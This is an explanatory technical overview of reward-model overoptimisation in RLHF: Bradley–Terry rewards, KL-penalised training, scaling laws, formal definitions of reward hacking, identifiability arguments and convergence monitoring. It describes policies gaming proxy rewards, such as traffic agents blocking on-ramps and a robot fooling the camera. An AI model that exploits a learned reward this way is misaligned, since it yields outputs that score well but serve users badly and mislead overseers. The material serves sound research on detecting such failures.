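# Telling a reward-model artefact from a genuine optimum: convergence, curvature and multi-start tests

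## How a policy is trained against a learned reward

Developers of language models often cannot write down what makes an output good, so they train a reward model to score outputs roughly as people would, and then train the language model to score well. The language model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The reward model's score, called the learned reward, stands in for the true reward, the quality people care about, which nobody usually observes during training. A high score may mean that the policy's outputs have become good, in which case the policy may be close to a genuine optimum, the best true reward attainable under the same constraints. The score may instead be an artefact, meaning that training has found outputs the reward model overrates. The tests researchers have proposed for distinguishing these cases differ in how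 much information they need from outside the learned reward.

### From comparisons to scores

Most learned rewards come from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and ask annotators which answer in each pair is better. To build the reward model, they replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y.

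The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is 0.73. If the annotator does prefer it, the model's error on this pair, called the Bradley–Terry loss, is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the annotator picks the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the dataset. A model that scored every answer equally would predict a probability of 0.5 for every pair, giving a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

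The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. A learned reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. The loss is also computed only on answers in the dataset, so the scores of very different answers depend on how the network generalises.

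### Optimising the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restricts the size of each update. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, the reference policy π₀, so that the objective becomes

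maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from the trained policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If training restricts the policy to a set of answers that had a total probability of 0.01 under the reference policy, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The exact solution to the penalised objective has π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). The policy stays near the reference when τ is large and concentrates on the top-scoring answers when τ is small, whether or not their scores are accurate.

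Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's parameters. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, so a larger n means more optimisation. Researchers usually convert n into a KL divergence from the reference with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had claimed it was an equality. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, and its best-of-n version never moves further than 0.69 nats from the reference, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when each answer is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat, which is plausible for long text. For short answers, published curves may overstate how far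 best-of-n has moved.

### The gold-reward design

Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. Measuring it requires the true reward at many points during training. Human labels are an expensive way to get it because the effects are small, each preference probability takes many labels to estimate, and fitting a curve takes many such estimates (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

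Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced human labellers with a large reward model, the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised the policy against one of the smaller models. The gold model's score counted as the true reward, so they could find the true reward of any output with one scoring pass. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels had none of the noise of human annotation.

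Most measurements of overoptimisation since then have used some version of this design, also because of cost. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and that making the gold model much larger than the models trained to imitate it reproduces this shortfall.

The design leaves out errors that arise when annotators choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their results might not transfer to human preferences because reward models are correlated with one another. In their experiments, the gold model and the models trained to imitate it shared an architecture.

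In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using users' votes as the preference. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Those stories were written by people, however, and the paper states that this agreement does not establish reliable preferences over what a policy writes after optimisation. A fall in gold scores in such an experiment therefore shows that the policy has diverged from the gold judge, but not whether its stories have become worse for readers.

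### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and fitted a formula for each optimisation method. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Gold reward at distance d | Peak at | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
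| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the rate at which it erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to outputs drifting away from the data on which the reward model was trained. They report the fitted values only in plots, so this best-of-n example uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward peaks at 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. It drops to 0.75 at d = 3, or 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 answers per prompt, and to zero at d = 4.

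For reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. The peak is at about 20 nats when the ratio is 2.5 and about 55 nats when it is 3, so a modest error in the fitted coefficients causes a large error in the predicted stopping point.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but it was kept because the alternatives tested fitted or extrapolated worse.

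These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. In one example, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the small model scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, the one the small model scored highest described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

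The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant while β shrank as reward models grew, so larger reward models had later and higher peaks. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only beyond a threshold. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss to 0.684, while 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Surprisingly, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one started higher and gained less.

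Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so a KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The KL penalty also did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL distance. It worked like stopping early, and it widened the gap between learned and gold reward, although the authors caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

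They also used the formula to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the predicted gain is βd log k, and the peak moves outwards by a factor of k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds, and left both assumptions for later work to examine.

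### What later work has added

The true reward often rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a learned reward, but this is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. This reward is wrong for every output but still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n cannot make the policy worse. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs it selects.

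The pattern recurs outside the original setting. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from scoring answers against written criteria, the gold score of a medical run peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score had kept rising to 72%. Raychev and colleagues saw a policy's gold Elo rating, which is based on pairwise contests, reach 803 and then fall to 501. Their results also showed that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how useful a learned reward is. Judges that reasoned before judging agreed more often with the gold judge, but judges trained to answer at once produced policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings.

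*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the curve to methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these, starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective. Rearranging that solution gives the reward as τ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly on the comparisons.

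The experiments covered DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on a summarisation task with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The measure of quality, in place of a gold reward, was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as distance increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The exception was the largest model trained with IPO, whose quality declined little or not at all. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

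None of this establishes how far a policy can safely move from its reference when the reward is learned from a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) addresses that question. In its model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of those answers is relevant to each prompt. A policy within K nats of a reference that ignores reward can gain at most s√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and even perfect knowledge of those allows a gain of at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), moving further from the reference allows no further gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend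 setting the divergence budget there.

Because of the logarithm, the recommended budget grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by log 500, about 6.2 nats, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, the same rule lets n grow in proportion to M. But p is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured for real prompts, so the rule describes how the budget should grow, not where it should start. The ceiling also flattens with distance but never falls, so it does not explain why the true reward falls.

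Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward reached grew with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For that reward model, log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and only the larger reward models separated the two. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not its position, which a developer would need in order to know when to stop. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

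## What separates an artefact from a genuine optimum

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted describe the average true reward over a whole course of optimisation. Deciding whether a particular trained policy is an artefact requires definitions that apply to a single policy.

### Definitions and a worked example

Write J_r(π) for the average learned reward of a policy π's outputs and J_R(π) for their average true reward. Let Π be the set of policies that training could have reached under the same constraints, for example the same limit on KL divergence. A policy π in Π is a genuine optimum if no policy in Π has a true reward more than a small tolerance ε above it. A high-scoring policy π is an artefact if some other policy π′ in Π satisfies both

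J_R(π′) > J_R(π) + ε and J_r(π′) ≤ J_r(π).

In words, π′ is clearly better than π, but π scores at least as high under the learned reward. The definition compares two policies because a single score means nothing by itself.

A policy that maximises the learned reward over Π must be either a genuine optimum or an artefact. If it is not a genuine optimum, some π′ beats it by more than ε, and the second inequality holds automatically. A policy that falls short of the maximum may be neither, because every better policy may also have a higher learned reward.

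A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose that every output is a number x from 0 to 10, and that the true reward is

R(x) = 4 · exp(−(x − 3)²/2),

a single peak of height 4 at x = 3. The learned reward adds a false peak at x = 8. In one version the false peak is narrow, 5 · exp(−(x − 8)²/0.02), and in the other it is broad, 5 · exp(−(x − 8)²/4.5).

| Output x | True reward | Learned reward, narrow false peak | Learned reward, broad false peak |
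|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| 6.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In both versions, the policy that maximises the learned reward always outputs 8, which scores 5. It is an artefact because its true reward is about 0.00001, while a policy that always outputs 3 would earn a true reward of 4.

An optimiser tends to find a broad false peak sooner than a narrow one. Suppose best-of-n draws its candidates uniformly at random from 0 to 10. The narrow peak scores higher than everything near 3 only in a strip 0.13 wide. Ten draws have a 13% chance of hitting that strip at least once, and a hundred draws have a 74% chance. The broad peak scores higher across a strip about 2 wide, which ten draws have an 89% chance of hitting.

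### Four ways to fall short

A trained policy can end below the best attainable true reward for four different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Training may have stopped too early. A policy that always outputs 2 has a learned reward of 2.43, and moving towards 3 would raise both rewards. More optimisation helps this policy at first, although it may later lead it to an artefact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that score poorly even on the reward being optimised, and a better optimiser can then change behaviour abruptly. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated running task, in which one group found a cartwheeling behaviour that outscored earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

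The optimiser may also have picked a candidate because its score was too high by chance. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With a hundred such options, it would be about 2.5 too high. The average overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this finding still held.

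Lucky errors inflate the score more than they worsen the choice of output. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations s and e. An output that scores u above the average then has an expected true reward u · s²/(s² + e²) above the average. If s and e are equal, half of the apparent gain is real on average. The highest-scoring output still has the highest expected true reward, and searching harder still raises the true reward on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts in, treats this kind of error as the easiest failure to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the discount to apply.

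A third possibility is that the reward model overrates a whole region because it had no data there. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this extremal failure and contrast it with regressional failure, the selection of lucky errors. (Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it.) They describe two causes of extremal failure. A simplified model may fit well where its data lie and badly elsewhere, such as a low-degree polynomial chosen because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure correctly. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. In the example, the false peak at 8 is an extremal failure if annotators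 never compared outputs near 8. A uniform discount can't correct it, because the error is concentrated where the optimiser ends up.

Finally, the labels themselves may be biased. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that tricked the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. If annotators judge from the same camera, they will make the same mistake, and more of their labels will entrench it. A shortcut learned from correct labels can look similar. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then reward length itself. Labels on long but empty answers would correct this shortcut, but they wouldn't help if annotators really do choose long answers for their length.

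### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means scoring well on a proxy but badly on the true objective. Two definitions of it have become standard references, and neither matches the definition of an artefact.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In their example, a robot cleans some of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, since no plan with a higher proxy score cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

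The harmless proxy becomes hackable once the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open subset, which roughly means that every small change to some policy's action probabilities stays in the set, then two unhackable rewards must rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards is constant over it.

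A simple version of the proof covers policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and then follow it. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every intermediate value of each reward. Under the first reward, any other policy π therefore has the same value as a mixture with some share α of the best policy. Under the second reward, it matches a mixture with some share β. If α and β differed, a mixture with a share halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which unhackability rules out. So α and β are equal for every π, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

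The theorem covers finite environments in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, however the environment behaves. It also holds when the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal for a given reward. But for a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are always unhackable, provided that at least two of the policies visit states and actions with different frequencies.

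A learned reward that is hackable in this sense may still train a good policy. The definition counts cases in which excellent behaviour gets a low score, and these do no harm if the optimiser never finds that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues write that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, which plays the same role as the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*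 (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

The one-dimensional example satisfies the definition. If the reference policy draws x evenly from 0 to 10, its average true reward is 1.00. The learned reward with the narrow false peak has a correlation of 0.89 with the true reward over the reference policy's outputs, but the optimised policy at 8 gets almost no true reward. With the broad peak, the correlation is only 0.11 but still positive.

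Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed, which correlated with the true reward in ordinary human driving. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In an experiment with language models, the gold reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. A proxy that fits the true reward well on the reference policy's outputs therefore does not guarantee a good result after optimisation.

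The base-policy threshold leaves out some artefacts. Suppose the true reward at 8 were 2 instead of 0. The optimised policy would exceed the reference policy's average of 1.00, so it would not be hacking by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. It would still be an artefact, because the true reward of a policy at 3 is twice as high. The threshold is the relevant one for deciding whether a trained policy is safe to prefer to its starting point, but it is too low for judging whether training has found the best policy available.

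### The two-worlds argument

The learned reward cannot by itself reveal whether the policy at 8 is an artefact. The argument has five steps.

1. In world A, the true reward is R(x), with one peak at 3. In world B, people also value outputs near 8, and the true reward equals the learned reward everywhere.
2. The learned reward, the reference policy and the trained policy are identical in the two worlds.
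3. A test that uses only these objects, with or without random numbers, therefore flags the trained policy with the same probability in both worlds.
4. The trained policy is an artefact in world A and a genuine optimum in world B.
5. The test's detection rate in world A is therefore equal to its false-alarm rate in world B.

A test that flags the artefact 90% of the time flags the genuine optimum just as often. This is true of any test computed from the learned reward and the policy, including those that use gradients, second derivatives, scores of slightly altered outputs or the results of restarting the optimiser from other points, however much computing power is available.

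Adding the original preference data helps only if the two true rewards differ where the data lie. Suppose all the comparisons involve outputs from 0 to 7. At x = 7 the narrow peak adds less than 10⁻²⁰ to the reward, so annotators would give each answer with practically the same probability in both worlds. Someone who thought the worlds equally likely before seeing the data should still think so afterwards.

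A broad peak is easier to detect. Annotators comparing outputs 1 and 5 choose each half the time in world A, where the two are equally good, but choose 5 about 66% of the time in world B with the broad peak. Roughly 75 comparisons would usually reveal the difference. Training on such labels from world A would also push the reward model away from the broad peak. The two worlds would remain practically indistinguishable only if the data stopped near x = 3, where the broad peak adds only 0.02. The argument therefore depends on where the data lie as well as on the shape of the error.

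*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a source of data as a function that takes the true reward and returns what a learner would observe. If two true rewards produce the same observations, anything computed from those observations must also be the same for both. Training a reward model, optimising a policy against it and testing the result are all computed from the observations, so none of them can tell the two rewards apart.

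The same paper shows that comparisons can determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided annotators compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments (short sequences of states and actions) infinitely often and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If they compare only complete trajectories, the reward is not fully determined, but the remaining ambiguity does not change which policies are optimal in that environment. The mistakes help because their frequency reveals how much two options differ in reward. Error-free comparisons, such as the gold labels of Gao and colleagues, reveal only the order.

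World A and world B are thus indistinguishable because coverage is missing. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learner trains in one environment and then uses the reward in another with very different reachable states, the reward it learns for those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others. They also prove a sharper result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the learner's data do not distinguish between rewards with the same average over those next states, then a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can take any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently.

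These theorems apply to infinite data and annotators who behave as the learner assumes. Real datasets are finite, which leaves more ambiguity. Real annotators also depart from the assumed pattern of mistakes, and then even unlimited data can make the learner confident in the wrong reward.

### Assumptions about the true reward

World A and world B need not be equally plausible. Someone might reasonably assume that an output's value changes gradually as the output changes. The narrow peak rises at up to 30 units of reward per unit of x, compared with 2.4 for the true peak at 3. A slope limit of 3 would rule out world B with the narrow peak, and a test for sharpness would then give the right answer. Experiments, discussed below, are needed to determine whether real artefacts sit on unusually sharp peaks.

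The same limit does not rule out the broad peak, whose steepest slope is 2.0. Any limit loose enough to allow the genuine peak at 3 also allows world B with the broad peak.

A slope limit can also be combined with the data, though it quickly becomes less useful further from the data. If comparisons show that the true reward at 7 is close to zero, and the slope never exceeds 3, then the true reward at 8 is at most about 3. That is less than the 4 available at x = 3, so the policy at 8 must be an artefact. If the comparisons stop at 6, and the true reward there is also close to zero, the upper limit at 8 rises to about 6, which is too high to show whether the policy is an artefact.

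Smoothness is an assumption about what people value, so it comes from outside the learned reward even though it requires no labels. It is also doubtful for text, where changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong, so the true reward can have narrow peaks too.

### Assumptions about the errors

Even if large errors are rare, they can account for most high scores, and optimisation selects for high scores. The chance that a high score is deserved therefore depends on how common errors are relative to merit among high-scoring outputs. Suppose that one output in 1,000 scores highly because of an error. If one in 100 scores highly on merit, errors make up about 9% of high scorers, but if only one in 100,000 does, they make up about 99%.

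A low average error doesn't protect against a false peak either. If test outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the narrow false peak causes an average absolute error of only 0.125. This error shrinks towards zero in proportion to the peak's width, but the optimised policy still loses nearly all of the 4 units available at x = 3.

Laidlaw and colleagues show what one can guarantee by staying near the reference policy π₀. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the reference policy's outputs, and σ_r and σ_R their standard deviations there. If π produces only outputs that π₀ can also produce, then

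(J_R(π) − J_R(π₀))/σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · [(J_r(π) − J_r(π₀))/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The χ² divergence is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over outputs drawn from π. It penalises outputs that are improbable under the reference policy far more heavily than the KL divergence does. In environments with many steps, the theorem applies to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising changes in the distribution of actions alone generally gives no such guarantee. For a language model that writes a single answer, the two distributions are the same.

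In the example with the narrow peak, ρ is 0.89. A policy that spreads its outputs evenly between 2 and 4 has a χ² divergence of 4. The formula guarantees that its true reward is at least 1.07 above the reference policy's, and the actual improvement is 2.42. A policy confined to the interval from 7.9 to 8.1 has a χ² divergence of 49 and receives no guarantee. An equally concentrated policy around 3 receives none either, although it is nearly optimal. The formula can therefore certify an improvement on the reference policy but cannot identify the optimum.

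The guarantee also depends on knowing ρ, which requires information about the true reward. In world B, ρ is 1 and the penalty disappears. A developer could estimate ρ by labelling a sample of the reference policy's outputs. But with 20 outputs, there is about a one-in-three chance that none falls where the narrow peak adds more than 0.1, and the correlation would then appear almost perfect.

Another possible assumption concerns the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of that threshold. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs and has a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily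 high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's, so a small KL divergence is not evidence of a genuine optimum.

The proof moves a little probability onto extreme outputs. Suppose a learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. At t = 1,000, that is one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand gains at least about 1 unit of average reward, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, raising the probability to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t fell as exp(−t) instead, raising it to 1/t would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however large t was.

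This result does not require errors to be independent of the true reward, but it does require rewards without an upper limit, so it does not apply to the one-dimensional example, where no score exceeds about 5. It also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find them. Capping the rewards or using light-tailed ones prevents the failure, although a cap can distort the objective when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

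For light-tailed errors, by contrast, they prove that the true reward V grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, provided that V is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error X, and that the learned reward has a continuous distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction using a different approach. It finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normal, but when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true values.

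The tail of the learned reward can be estimated without labels, unlike most properties that matter here. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores appeared light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring sequences, and found that a policy using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have moved 13.35 nats from the reference policy for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out rare extreme scores.

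Light-tailed errors are not enough unless they are also independent of the true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every value of V. Yet among outputs with extremely high scores, the average true reward approaches zero, because a large error on a mediocre output is far more probable than an exceptional output. Kwa and colleagues think this sort of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, even though reward models appear to have light tails. If they are right, reward models satisfy the measurable condition, light tails, but not independence.

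A test that assumes serious errors occur only far from the training data would accept outputs near the data and flag the rest. It would flag the policy at 8 in both worlds, because annotators have never seen outputs near 8 in either. An output's distance from the data measures how little we know about its value, and is evidence against the output only if we also believe that unfamiliar outputs are rarely excellent.

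### New labels

Asking people about outputs near 8 quickly distinguishes the two worlds. An annotator comparing 8 with 3 chooses 3 with probability 0.98 in world A and 0.27 in world B. Five independent annotators all choose 3 with probability 0.91 in world A and about 0.001 in world B. The labels have to come from the region where the policy ended up, so judgements of the policy's own outputs are much more informative than additional labels near 3.

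Biased labels limit this remedy. In a hypothetical world C, outputs near 8 are worthless but look good to annotators, who prefer them exactly as often as in world B. New labels from the same annotators would have the same distribution in both worlds, so they could not distinguish B from C. That would take a judge who can detect what the annotators miss, for example by running a program instead of reading it.

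## Convergence checks

Judging a policy's outputs takes time and money, but every training run produces measurements of its progress at no extra cost. Developers use these measurements to decide whether a run has converged, meaning that more training would no longer change the policy much. The measurements depend only on the learned reward and the policy, so by the two-worlds argument they cannot distinguish an artefact from a genuine optimum. They can show whether the run has converged, although a flat curve is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

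### What developers monitor

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, says the penalised reward should keep rising if PPO training is working. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends monitoring the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens), the average reward and its spread, the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gradient's size, and the rate of badly formatted outputs. Verma suggests alarms for conditions such as an entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps or a KL divergence above about 0.5, as starting points for developers to adjust. A rising reward doesn't guarantee that training is working, since in one of Verma's runs it climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

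Developers usually treat a run as converged when the reward has levelled off, the gradient is small, and the KL divergence and entropy are steady, but each of these signs has more than one possible cause.

Reward can plateau because the policy has reached an optimum or because it has stopped exploring. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to research questions using text and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Entropy dropped sharply and reward levelled off while the agent could still improve. When their procedure detects a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau, it returns to the last checkpoint before the fall, lowers the learning rate and raises the entropy bonus. Validation scores rose after such a restart, but Tang and colleagues were also increasing the tool budget, so the restart may not explain the whole gain. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL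 Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar plateau with a standard algorithm, where entropy had largely run out after about 175 steps and test scores stalled. Scores kept improving with a method that held entropy stable.

Steady entropy does not show that a policy is good. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task, and that entropy did not reliably indicate performance on most benchmarks. A steady KL divergence shows only that the policy's distance from the reference has stopped changing. The policy could still be switching from one favoured output to another that is equally improbable under the reference.

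The gradient can be small even when the policy is very bad. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, worth 0 and 1, and gives the better one with probability p. If it has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient norm is √2 · p(1 − p). This is 0.35 at p = 0.5, but 0.0014 both at p = 0.001, where the policy is almost as bad as possible, and at p = 0.999, where it is almost perfect.

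Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. For any prompt, the gradient norm is at most

6 · L · γ · s^(2/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards of the policy's answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ limits how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If nearly all of a policy's answers to a prompt score the same, training has almost nothing to learn from, however low that score is.

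Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets using the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose answers had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved those answers. Raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. A little supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped much more. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. The entropy bonus may have worked better for Tang and colleagues because they applied it to a checkpoint that still explored, whereas the rewards for these prompts lacked spread from the start.

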